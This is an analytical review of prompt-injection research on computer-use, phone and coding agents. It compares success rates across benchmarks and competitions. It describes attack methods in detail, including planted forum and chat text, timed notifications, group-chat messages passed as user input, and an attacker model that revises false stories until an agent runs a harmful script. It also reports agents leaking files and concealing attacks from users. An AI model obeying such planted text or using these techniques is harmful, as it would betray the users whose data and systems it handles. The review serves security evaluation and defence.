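In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked phone agents through posts, reviews, messages and other content that ordinary users can write. They edited saved screenshots from ten apps to make 1,111 test images. An attack succeeded if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted. Success rates ranged from 23.0% to 30.2% across five models.

In their threat model, Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker knows the user's goal, but they gave it to the language model that wrote the attack text. They also tailored the goals to the attacks by first locating the parts of each screen where an attacker could place text, then having a model write a user goal that made all of them plausible places to tap. This was meant to ensure that failures came from the attack and not from trouble reading the screen. But an agent might then tap the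 attacker's text simply because it seems to fit a vague request. The researchers acknowledge that they have no matched test on unaltered screenshots, so it is unclear what share of the successes the attack caused.

Attack success depended much more on the action the attacker wanted than on the choice of model. When text encouraged GPT-4o-mini to wait, it did so 88% of the time, while attempts to make agents go back, press and hold, or type something had the lowest success rates. Making an agent wait does little harm by itself, so the overall success rate combines minor disruptions with more serious actions, such as granting an app a permission.

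A vague request may make any attack easier. *Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with computer-use agents that consulted web pages and messages for help installing software. Planted text claimed that the installation required an extra step, such as downloading another package or sending a local file. The user's request either stated only the overall goal or also prescribed the procedure. A trial counted as a success if the agent showed an intention to follow the planted text, so the results are attempt rates.

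All seven models did better with the detailed request. The rate fell from 75.2% to 45.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 51.8% to 36.9% for GPT-5.1. A detailed request leaves the agent fewer decisions to make from the page, so the page's author has less to influence. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing both what users ask for and how precisely they tend to word their requests.

The same study offers mixed evidence on whether attacks work better when they resemble the user's task. Extra downloads, which look like part of an installation, succeeded in 63.2% of trials, compared with 31.2% for actions such as subscribing to a post. But sending a local file to a stranger, which has little to do with installing software, succeeded in 61.2%. Every attack also came with a reason tied to the installation, so the results don't show how much that reason helped.

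### Changing only what the attacker knows

None of these experiments varies the attacker's knowledge of the task while keeping everything else the same, and such comparisons appear to be rare. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) varies a smaller piece of knowledge, the names of the user and the model, from which the attacker can't tell what the user wants. Attacks with the correct names succeeded 4.1% more often, and those with wrong guesses did slightly worse than attacks without names. A wrong guess can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, as the inequality allows.

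Guo and colleagues replaced their tailored texts with fixed templates, and the attack success rate fell from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The drop may be only partly due to not knowing the user's goal, because the templates were also not adapted to the content of the screen or the style of the app, and the template images did not go through a later quality check.

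Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed against GPT-5.6 Luna. They had another model rewrite them to apply only under a stated condition, concern the same topic as the user's task, and change only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. This shows that the original attacks had missed real weaknesses. It can't show which of the three changes was responsible, and the rewriting model could also alter the user's task. The researchers had chosen GPT-5.6 Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so the success rate could only stay at zero or rise.

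A better experiment would hold constant the attacker's goal, where the text appears, the success test and the number of attempts. One writer would compose attacks knowing nothing about the task, another would see the page, and a third would also see the request. The difference in success rate between the last two would measure the value of knowing the request. To measure $s_0$, researchers would then test each text written for one request on agents given other requests. The cases in *Beyond Instruction Override* would be a good starting point because they already vary only the attacker's argument.

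To estimate the risk to users, researchers would also need *q*, the chance that an attacker guesses the user's request correctly. *q* depends on what people ask their agents to do on each kind of page. The companies that run the agents can measure it best because they handle the requests.

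## Full-task tests in simulated computers

Many of the success rates reported so far come from tests on a single step, a saved page or a set of simulated tools. A full-task test lets an agent work until it finishes or gives up, then checks the state of the computer. This can show whether an agent that falls for a planted message goes on to do damage. Because a successful attack may delete or leak files, researchers run these tests on computers and websites that they can wipe afterwards.

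### A desktop joined to copies of websites

Liao and colleagues released *RedTeamCUA* in May 2025 and revised it in 2026. They needed both a desktop and websites closed off from the internet, but existing test environments offered only one or the other. OSWorld simulates a desktop, but its browser opens the live internet, where an attack could harm strangers. WebArena, a collection of copied websites, is closed off from the internet but has no desktop.

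The researchers combined the two kinds of environment. Their agents operate an Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that can be reset after each run. The browser opens private copies of a forum like Reddit, a file-sharing service like Google Drive and a chat service like Slack. An attack placed in a website comment can therefore result in a missing file on the user's machine.

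The benchmark has nine user goals, three each for installing software, changing a system setting and setting up a coding project. For each goal, the agent has to look up instructions online and carry them out. There are 24 attacker goals, such as sending a private file to a stranger, deleting data or stopping a service. Each pairing of a user goal with an attacker goal has four variants, because the user's request may be general or specific and the attacker's text may be ordinary language or code. That makes 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 cases, but the published percentages fit a total of about 834, so some cases seem to be missing from the results.

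The attacker can write only where an ordinary user can, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The attacker claims in the planted text that the harmful action is a necessary part of the task the page is about. The set-up helps the attacker by giving the agents the computer's administrator password and permission to use it, and by naming real files in the attacks on files. Liao and colleagues defend the use of real file names by arguing that an attacker could guess common ones, and that some targets are system files present on every such machine.

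In most of the tests, a script first takes the agent to the page with the attacker's text. The researchers added this shortcut because GPT-4o often failed to find the page, and a test can't show whether an agent resists an attack it never reaches. The agent then has ten steps. Each case runs three times, and the attack counts as successful if any run succeeds.

### Attempts and completions

A program checks the computer to decide whether an attack succeeded. GPT-4o identifies attempts by reading the agent's output and judging whether the agent was pursuing the attacker's goal. The attempt rates are therefore less certain than the success rates, but they include cases where the agent pursued the attacker's goal without achieving it.

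| Agent | Attempted in at least one run | Succeeded in at least one run | Succeeded in all three runs | Average success per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 42.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 21.6% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Operator, with every confirmation approved | 47.8% | 30.9% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

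When Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, ran with its safety checks working and a user who stopped suspicious actions, 7.6% of attacks succeeded in at least one run.

GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases and achieved it in 66.2%. The gap between attempts and successes is widest for attacks that steal files. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to leak a file in 88.3% of these attacks but never succeeded. In the chat service, where sending a file is easier, it always tried and succeeded in 30% of cases. The ten-step limit probably prevented some thefts, since an agent has to find the file, copy its contents and post them somewhere.

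A low attack success rate can make a model look safer than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attacks more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means it was easier to mislead, but it completed fewer of them.

*WASP* (2025), a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, found a similar gap in web agents. It also limits the attacker to text that an ordinary user could post, on copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. Agents began to follow the attacks in up to 86% of cases but often failed to complete the attacker's goal. The paper calls this protection "security by incompetence", and it disappears as agents improve.

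Counting an attack as successful if any of three runs succeeds gives a higher figure than a single run would. The paper also reports how many attacks succeeded at least twice, which makes it possible to calculate the last column of the table. If *N* is the number of successful runs out of three, then

$$\text{average success per run}=\frac{P(N\ge 1)+P(N\ge 2)+P(N=3)}{3}.$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 32.3%. If every case had that chance of success in each of three independent runs, about 69% of cases would succeed at least once and 3% would succeed all three times. The actual figures were 42.9% and 21.6%, so successes were concentrated in cases that worked repeatedly, while most of the others never worked. An attacker who could test texts beforehand would keep the reliable ones and have a much better chance than 32.3%.

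The attack's success also depended on what the user wanted done with the instructions. In one variant, the user asked the agent to find a command and report it without running it. Neither computer-use version of Claude carried out the attacker's goal in any run, but GPT-4o still did in 37% of cases. An agent that only has to report an answer has little reason to open a terminal, so an instruction to run something is more obviously out of place.

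### Starting from the user's request

Liao and colleagues then had agents do 50 of the tasks from the beginning, with up to 50 steps. The researchers read through each run and recorded where the attack stopped. Their counts allow the success rate to be split into three parts:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{reach})\times P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{reach})\times P(\text{complete}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

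Of the 50 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 never got to the attacker's text, which leaves 35. In three of those, the agent ignored the text and continued with the user's task. It attempted the attacker's goal in the other 32, failed in seven and succeeded in 25. The overall rate is therefore

$$\frac{35}{50}\times\frac{32}{35}\times\frac{25}{32}\approx 0.70\times 0.91\times 0.78\approx 0.50.$$

The same calculation works for four other agents:

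| Agent | Reached the text | Attempted, if reached | Completed, if attempted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Operator, with every confirmation approved | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
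| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

The researchers chose the 50 tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often in the earlier tests, so these rates don't estimate the risk of an ordinary task. Competitions that count every attempt report far lower rates. The user's request already directs the agent to the place where the attacker has written, so the first column measures only how often the agent finds its way there, not how likely a user is to encounter an attack.

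On the same 50 tasks, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded 100% of the time when the agent started at the attacker's text. The fall to 50% is partly due to navigation, but the earlier figure also allowed three tries per task, whereas the full tests recorded one outcome. Choosing tasks on which attacks had already succeeded also guaranteed a high starting figure, and some of those attacks would have failed if the original test had been repeated.

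When attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Operator succeeded, the agent always completed the user's task as well. A user who found the software installed would have no obvious reason to suspect that the agent had done anything else.

### Whether capability raises the risk

Attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published Opus 4.5 result covers only 46 of the 50 tasks, but the rate would still be 76% if the attacks on the other four had failed.

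The attack success rate rose because Opus 4.5 was better at finding the page and at carrying out what it attempted. Once it had reached the text, it attempted the attacker's goal slightly less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 89% of runs compared with 91%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had kept its attempt rate but matched Opus 4.5's skill at the other two stages, its attack success rate would have been about 85%.

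Opus 4.6 reached every page and completed every attack it attempted, but in 25 of the 50 runs it identified the planted text as an attack and continued with the user's task. Opus 4.5 did this in only three. If Opus 4.6 had attempted attacks as often as Opus 4.5 did, about 89% would have succeeded, so its better detection more than offset its greater skill at carrying them out.

Liao and colleagues conclude that greater capability without better defences can increase the danger, and their counts support this. As an agent gets better at navigation and execution, the first and third terms approach 1, and only its resistance to manipulation limits the attack success rate. But the models also differ in training, and five agents on 50 selected tasks can't establish a general trend. The attack text also stayed the same, so Opus 4.6's 50% may not hold against an attacker who learns how it detects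 attacks.

A larger comparison also finds no simple relationship between capability and vulnerability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a service, with 56 possible attacks. The agents had no screen and typed one terminal command at a time, so the results apply to multimodal agents only by analogy. The attacker could place text in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives or program output. This is broader access than a forum comment gives, though a downloaded project could contain most of these.

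Nguyen and colleagues measured success in two ways. Averaged across the models tested, a language-model judge found that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent, while automatic checks for traces such as altered credentials found 15.4%. The two measures sometimes differ considerably, as with GPT-5.4, whose rate was 12.6% according to the judge and 19.6% according to the checks. Compared with human reviewers, the judge tended to miss compromises.

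The judge counted GPT-5 as compromised in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, but GPT-5.4's rate was well below GPT-5's. Across the models, scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had only a weak negative correlation with attack success (−0.28). GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs.

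Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short. It may have avoided some attacks because its runs ended before it reached them.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the software around the model. The researchers took attacks that had worked in their own simple harness and repeated them with the same model and task in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. The commercial tools probably prevented some of the others, but attacks chosen because they succeeded once would not all succeed again even in the original harness.

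### The dispute over access

Liao and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can rewrite a whole page or put a pop-up anywhere. Their examples include *EIA*, in which the attacker controls the page's code, and *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, ACL 2025).

Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to tasks in OSWorld and in VisualWebArena, the test environment that Wu and colleagues used. People would usually recognize and ignore these pop-ups, but agents clicked them 86% of the time on average. The pop-ups also reduced the agents' success on their users' tasks by 47%. A click counted as a successful attack, so the 86% is closer to an attempt rate than to the success rates in *RedTeamCUA*, which count only attacks that changed the computer.

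An attacker could get the access these studies assume by contaminating a software library, working for the site, breaking into it or building a fraudulent site. Advertisements let outsiders put content on pages they don't own, but an advertiser usually controls only a fixed space and can't cover the page or alter its buttons.

The objection is strong for an agent that stays on a few large platforms, where an outsider can write a comment but can't redesign the site. It is much weaker for an agent that follows search results, since anyone can publish a page and control everything on it. Tests with pop-ups are therefore more informative about hostile and compromised sites than about the marketplace where the kettle seller has a listing. Simulations can't show how often agents visit each kind of site.

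The text-only attacker in *RedTeamCUA* also has advantages that a stranger may lack. In one of the chat tasks, the user tells the agent to ask a named IT specialist for help, and the planted text arrives as a chat message. To send that message, an attacker would have to be the specialist, take over the specialist's account or be able to post in the same conversation. Of the three sites, the chat service had the highest attack success rates, perhaps because agents trust a direct message more than a public comment.

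### Messages that arrive by themselves

An attacker may be able to put a box on a phone's screen without controlling any page. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with text messages, which appear as notifications over whatever app is open. The attacker needs to know only the phone's number. A collapsed notification shows only about 40 characters, but it covers 13.4% of the screen and often hides a search bar or button.

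The researchers tried two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker sends a notification with a false message that the agent's task is finished. In the second, the notification arrives while the model is deciding what to do, which typically takes 3 to 12 seconds. The agent doesn't look at the screen again during this time. If the notification covers the button the agent has chosen, the agent taps the notification instead.

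They tested agents on 61 of the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real Android apps running on a simulated phone. For an agent that ran on GPT-4o and read both screenshots and the accessibility tree, the results were:

| Attack | Agent misled or disrupted | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61% |
| False text | 59% | 39% |
| Timing | 25% | 34% |
| Both | 72% | 20% |

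The timing attack requires the attacker to know more than a phone number, because the researchers sent each notification when the model started reasoning, which a stranger can't see. However, if an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, a message sent at random might still arrive while the model is reasoning.

The highest attack success rate on these tasks was 93%, against an agent running on GLM-4V-Plus. That agent completed only 13% of the tasks without an attack and 11% with one. This was partly because some tasks were already done at the start, such as turning on Wi-Fi that was on by default, so an agent that stopped immediately still passed. After the researchers corrected for this, the agent completed 2%. A text-only agent completed more tasks under attack, 16% instead of 3%, because the false message interrupted it when it was stuck in a loop. The 93% rate is therefore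 evidence that an agent was easily misled, but it is not a good measure of how much the user lost.

Attackers can also reach an agent through group chats, without controlling a page. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's machine and connects to messaging services and email. The researchers gave it a virtual machine, test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The services were real, but the researchers owned every account and asset at risk. OpenClaw received the planted material as text or code, not through screenshots.

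The 169 cases cover messages in group chats, emails, a file on the machine, public code repositories and an online tutorial. The attacker might want to switch off the firewall, obtain private emails or transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5.3 judged whether each attack had succeeded, and where possible the researchers also checked for evidence such as a sent email or a completed transaction. Attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%.

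Every attack through a group chat succeeded against all five models, even when the sender had no other connection to the agent. Zhao and colleagues traced this to the harness, which passed messages from members of a group to the model under the "user" role, whereas content from tools had a separate label. The model had little reason to treat a stranger's message differently from its user's instructions. Removing the 15 group-chat cases changes the results considerably:

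| Model | All 169 cases | The 154 cases without group chats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.9% |

Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats, so correcting the label might protect its users more than any further improvement to the model. Two of the other three came through code repositories, where the harmful behaviour was in the code itself. Attacks through code repositories succeeded in all four cases against each of the other models, but four cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

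The 1.9% is also far below the same model's 50% in *RedTeamCUA*. Neither figure measures the model's security in general. One comes from tasks chosen because attacks on them had worked, and the other from a fixed set of techniques applied to emails, files, repositories and a tutorial. The tests also used different software, and only one involved a screen.

### An attacker who rehearses

The attackers in these tests mostly use texts written in advance and don't revise them when an agent refuses. Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conartist*, give the attacker a chance to practise. Another language model plays the attacker and works against a copy of the agent as follows:

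1. It watches the agent do the user's task and notes which files, pages and messages the agent reads.
2. It chooses material that an outsider could edit and adds a false claim related to the task.
3. It adds further text that makes the harmful action look like a sensible response to that claim.
4. If the agent refuses, it studies the agent's reasons and changes the story or the place where the text appears.

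In one of the paper's examples, an agent refused to run a script that would delete files. It ran the same script after the researchers added a false error to a log and described the script as the repair, which made running it seem like part of the user's task.

The main test has 576 cases in OpenClaw, covering work such as handling email, databases and travel bookings. Rong and colleagues compare the state of the simulated environment before and after each run, and check whether any data or messages reached the attacker. With up to three attempts per case, the success rates were:

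| Model | Plain instruction | MUZZLE | *Conartist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 17.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 11.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.6% | 17.2% |

MUZZLE, an earlier method that also revises its attacks, was designed for web agents, so adapting it to OpenClaw may have put it at a disadvantage. A study that tried only a plain instruction, as in the first column, would have found all four models completely secure, even though an attacker with the same access and more preparation could succeed in roughly a sixth to a third of cases.

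Some attacks work because the agent is suspicious. An agent may open a link to check whether a message is genuine, when opening the link is all the attacker wanted. In another case, an agent read a traveller's private profile before deciding that a request for card details was malicious. It refused to send the details, but it had already looked at data it had no need to see. Recognizing an attack therefore protects the user only if the agent does so early enough and its checks are themselves safe.

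Rong and colleagues also ran 24 of the forum cases from *RedTeamCUA*, in which the agent works through the screen. The attack succeeded in 16 cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and in 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but the successes show that the method isn't limited to agents that use text-based tools.

These results depend on access that few outsiders have. During practice, the attacker knows the user's exact task and can read everything the agent does, including its reasons for refusing. In a separate test without this access, the attacker chose from strategies learned earlier and could not see the agent's responses. The attacks succeeded 3.65% of the time when the researchers also changed the goal of the user's task, and 2.78% of the time when they assigned tasks at random.

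Those figures come close to measuring how well an attack works after a wrong guess about the user's request, which earlier experiments on the attacker's knowledge did not measure. The comparison with 32.1% doesn't isolate the effect of guessing wrong, though, because the attacker also lost the ability to revise the attack. It is also unclear how much each part of the method contributes. Removing either of two components reduced success on Qwen3.5-Plus to about 2%, below the 3.0% for a fixed, handwritten attack, so the reduced versions may not have been working properly.

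Attackers can practise cheaply. The attacks cost 8 to 12 US cents per case in OpenClaw and $0.92 to $4.42 in the forum tests, where each case took 52 minutes on average. An attacker who can't find out what a user will ask could therefore prepare for many likely requests. This could bring the success rate back towards 32.1% if requests are predictable enough and if one page can hold several false stories without the agent treating it as suspicious.

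## Attack competitions and developers' own tests

In *Conartist*, a language model carried out the attacks, following a procedure that its designers had chosen. In a competition, people attack models to win a prize and may use any method they like. They try ideas that a single research team would probably miss, but the organisers lose control over who attacks which model and how hard each person tries.

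### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models in 41 scenarios.

Each scenario is an unfinished conversation in which a user has given the agent a harmless task and the agent has started it. The last thing the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains one gap for the attacker to fill. The agent then gets one turn, in which it can use its tools several times. There are 18 scenarios for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for computer-use agents.

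For the computer-use scenarios, the researchers built simple web pages, such as booking systems and moderation dashboards, and put the gaps in places such as sidebars and advertisements. In one scenario, the user asks for a single pack of coffee, and the attacker writes a note on the product page to make the agent order three. The harmful action is always the same kind of work as the user's task.

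In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack must pass two judges to succeed. The first is a program that checks whether the agent took the harmful action, such as clicking a particular button. The second is a language model that scores the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always include hiding the attack from the user, and the attack must score above 7 on each. In the published coffee example, the agent's reply revealed nothing suspicious, but the attack failed because the agent bought one pack as asked. Seven of the other scenarios check only the action and two check only the reply, so the meaning of "success" varies somewhat between scenarios.

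Dziemian and colleagues call these conditions more permissive than real ones, because entrants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that usually protect their models, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. In a later test on one model, Kimi K2, reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 30%. However, entrants couldn't follow up on an attack once the agent had replied, whereas a real attacker might be able to in a longer conversation.

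Some attacks succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions had only a weak negative correlation with the attack success rate (−0.31), which could be due to chance with so few models.

Ten of the models could read images and so took part in the computer-use scenarios. Attacks there succeeded 3.13% of the time, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, while Opus 4.5's was 1.1% and 0.6%. The paper's statement that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in tool use is therefore wrong. The published confidence interval for computer use, 2.96% to 3.31%, is too narrow to describe computer use in general because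 it doesn't account for the uncertainty from testing only eight scenarios.

### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

Entrants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging (67,634 of 271,588), so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The rate per submission depends partly on how well entrants judge their own work. If they had submitted only attacks they were sure about, this rate would have been higher with the same models. The rate per attempt avoids this problem, but it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, including any that would have passed.

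Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable per scenario. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of the final results. Of the remaining 37, entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all of them and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%). The scenario count can only rise as entrants make more attempts, and they made about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5.

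The requirement to hide the attack lowers all these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed that check. Dividing its 0.5% rate by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Users are better off if the agent's reply reveals the attack, but by then the agent may already have sent the email or spent the money.

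Competitions even differ in what they count as an attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests, gives rates of 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt for a competition in November 2026. This range is similar to the Arena's, but the tracker counts each user message as an attempt, and Gray Swan's competitions also cover jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help from a model.

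### Repeated tries

An attacker with 100 tries at 0.5% each has a 39% chance of at least one success only if the tries are independent. For Opus 4.5 that is doubtful, partly because scenarios differ. Suppose entrants spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and the 24 in which Opus 4.5 never failed were truly safe. The success rate in the other 13 would then be about 1.4% per try. An attacker with 100 tries in a randomly chosen scenario would succeed with probability

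$$\frac{13}{37}\left[1-(1-0.0142)^{100}\right]\approx 27\%.$$

The same thing happens whenever the chance of success *p* varies between cases. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of *p*,

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k.$$

The left side is the actual chance of at least one success in *k* tries, if tries within a case are independent. The right side is an estimate of that chance based on the average success rate, and it is too high unless every case is equally hard.

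Attack texts also differ in how often they work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance, only about one in 200 would have worked again. So a few texts work often, while most hardly ever do. An attacker who found one of those few in private could do far better than 39%.

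Skill matters as well. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that all presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Someone who starts with a template like that has much better odds than the average entrant.

Tests that report success at several budgets show how far off the simple calculation can be. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's own tests on a graphical interface without safeguards, as VentureBeat reported them.

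| Model | Success in one try | Tries allowed | Measured success | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The prediction that assumes independent tries is fairly close for ten tries and far too high for a hundred, which is consistent with the inequality. The attacker succeeds early on the easy cases, then spends most of the remaining tries on cases where attacks rarely or never succeed. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate for a hundred tries from the rate for one, and have to measure both.

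### Why one model scores 0.5% and 83%

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the Arena, yet attacks succeeded against it 83% of the time in the full-task tests of *RedTeamCUA*. Other tests of the same model fall in between:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, all settings | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Arena, computer use | Attempts | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attacks | 1.4% |
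| Arena, rerun of attacks that had beaten any model | Attacks | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attacks | 8.0% |
| Arena, scenarios lost at least once | Scenarios | 35.1% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 100 tries | 63% |
| *RedTeamCUA*, full tasks | Selected tasks, one recorded outcome each | 83% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between the first row and the last. The 0.5% is an average over everything entrants tried, including clumsy first drafts. The 83% covers only the tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often in earlier, repeated runs, though it counts one outcome per task.

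But selection can't be the whole explanation. Dziemian and colleagues also selected the attacks they reran, choosing 2,679 that had each succeeded against at least one model, and only 2.5% of these worked against Opus 4.5.

The success rule accounts for another part of the difference. *RedTeamCUA* checks only whether the harmful task was carried out, and by that rule Opus 4.5's rate in the Arena would be about 2%. The agents also worked in different software. In the Arena, Opus 4.5 had one turn and no extended reasoning, while in *RedTeamCUA* it had the administrator's password and up to 50 steps on a desktop.

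The user's request may matter just as much. *RedTeamCUA* asks the agent to follow instructions from a web page, which gives it more reason to do what the page says than it would have when sorting emails or ordering coffee. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time for Opus 4.5, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

The 0.5% is useful for comparing Opus 4.5 with the other models in the Arena, which faced the same scenarios and many of the same attackers. The 83% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let Opus 4.5 follow installation instructions from a public forum.

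The published success rates from Anthropic's browser test don't show how the successful attacks were distributed across environments. The attacker was an internal program that adapted its attacks and had 100 tries in each environment. Each rate covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which suggests only 20 to 30 environments. With 3,000 attempts, a rate of 1.4% would mean 42 successes. If these all came from one environment, the agent withstood every attack in the others. But the same rate could also mean one or two successes in every environment, so that an attacker who kept trying could beat the agent in any of them.

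The test shows how much protection can come from outside the model. The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5, which removed most of the difference between the two. The safeguards in the test on Opus 4.6 were less effective against a persistent attacker, lowering the success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Results for newer models

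Developers now publish results on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions alongside results from their own tests. The rates in this table are much lower than those for earlier models, but the developers reported most of them themselves.

| Model | Attacker | Tries | Safeguards | Success rate | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% | OpenAI |
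| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI, from a test with Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's test | 15 | Unclear | 2.3% | Gray Swan |

The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the Arena measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of single attempts, whereas Astra's figure is the estimated chance of at least one failure in 15 tries, averaged over the scenarios. A model that failed 8.5% of the time on each of 15 independent tries would fail at least once about 74% of the time.

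Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both of OpenAI's tests, but much more against OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the success rate of the attacks from Gray Swan fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra, so some of the larger gain may be specific to the way GPT-Red attacks. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the fixed prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe a similar precaution for prompt injection.

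OpenAI's tests also suggest that planted text remains a harder problem than hostile users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The 3.77% figure is for attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

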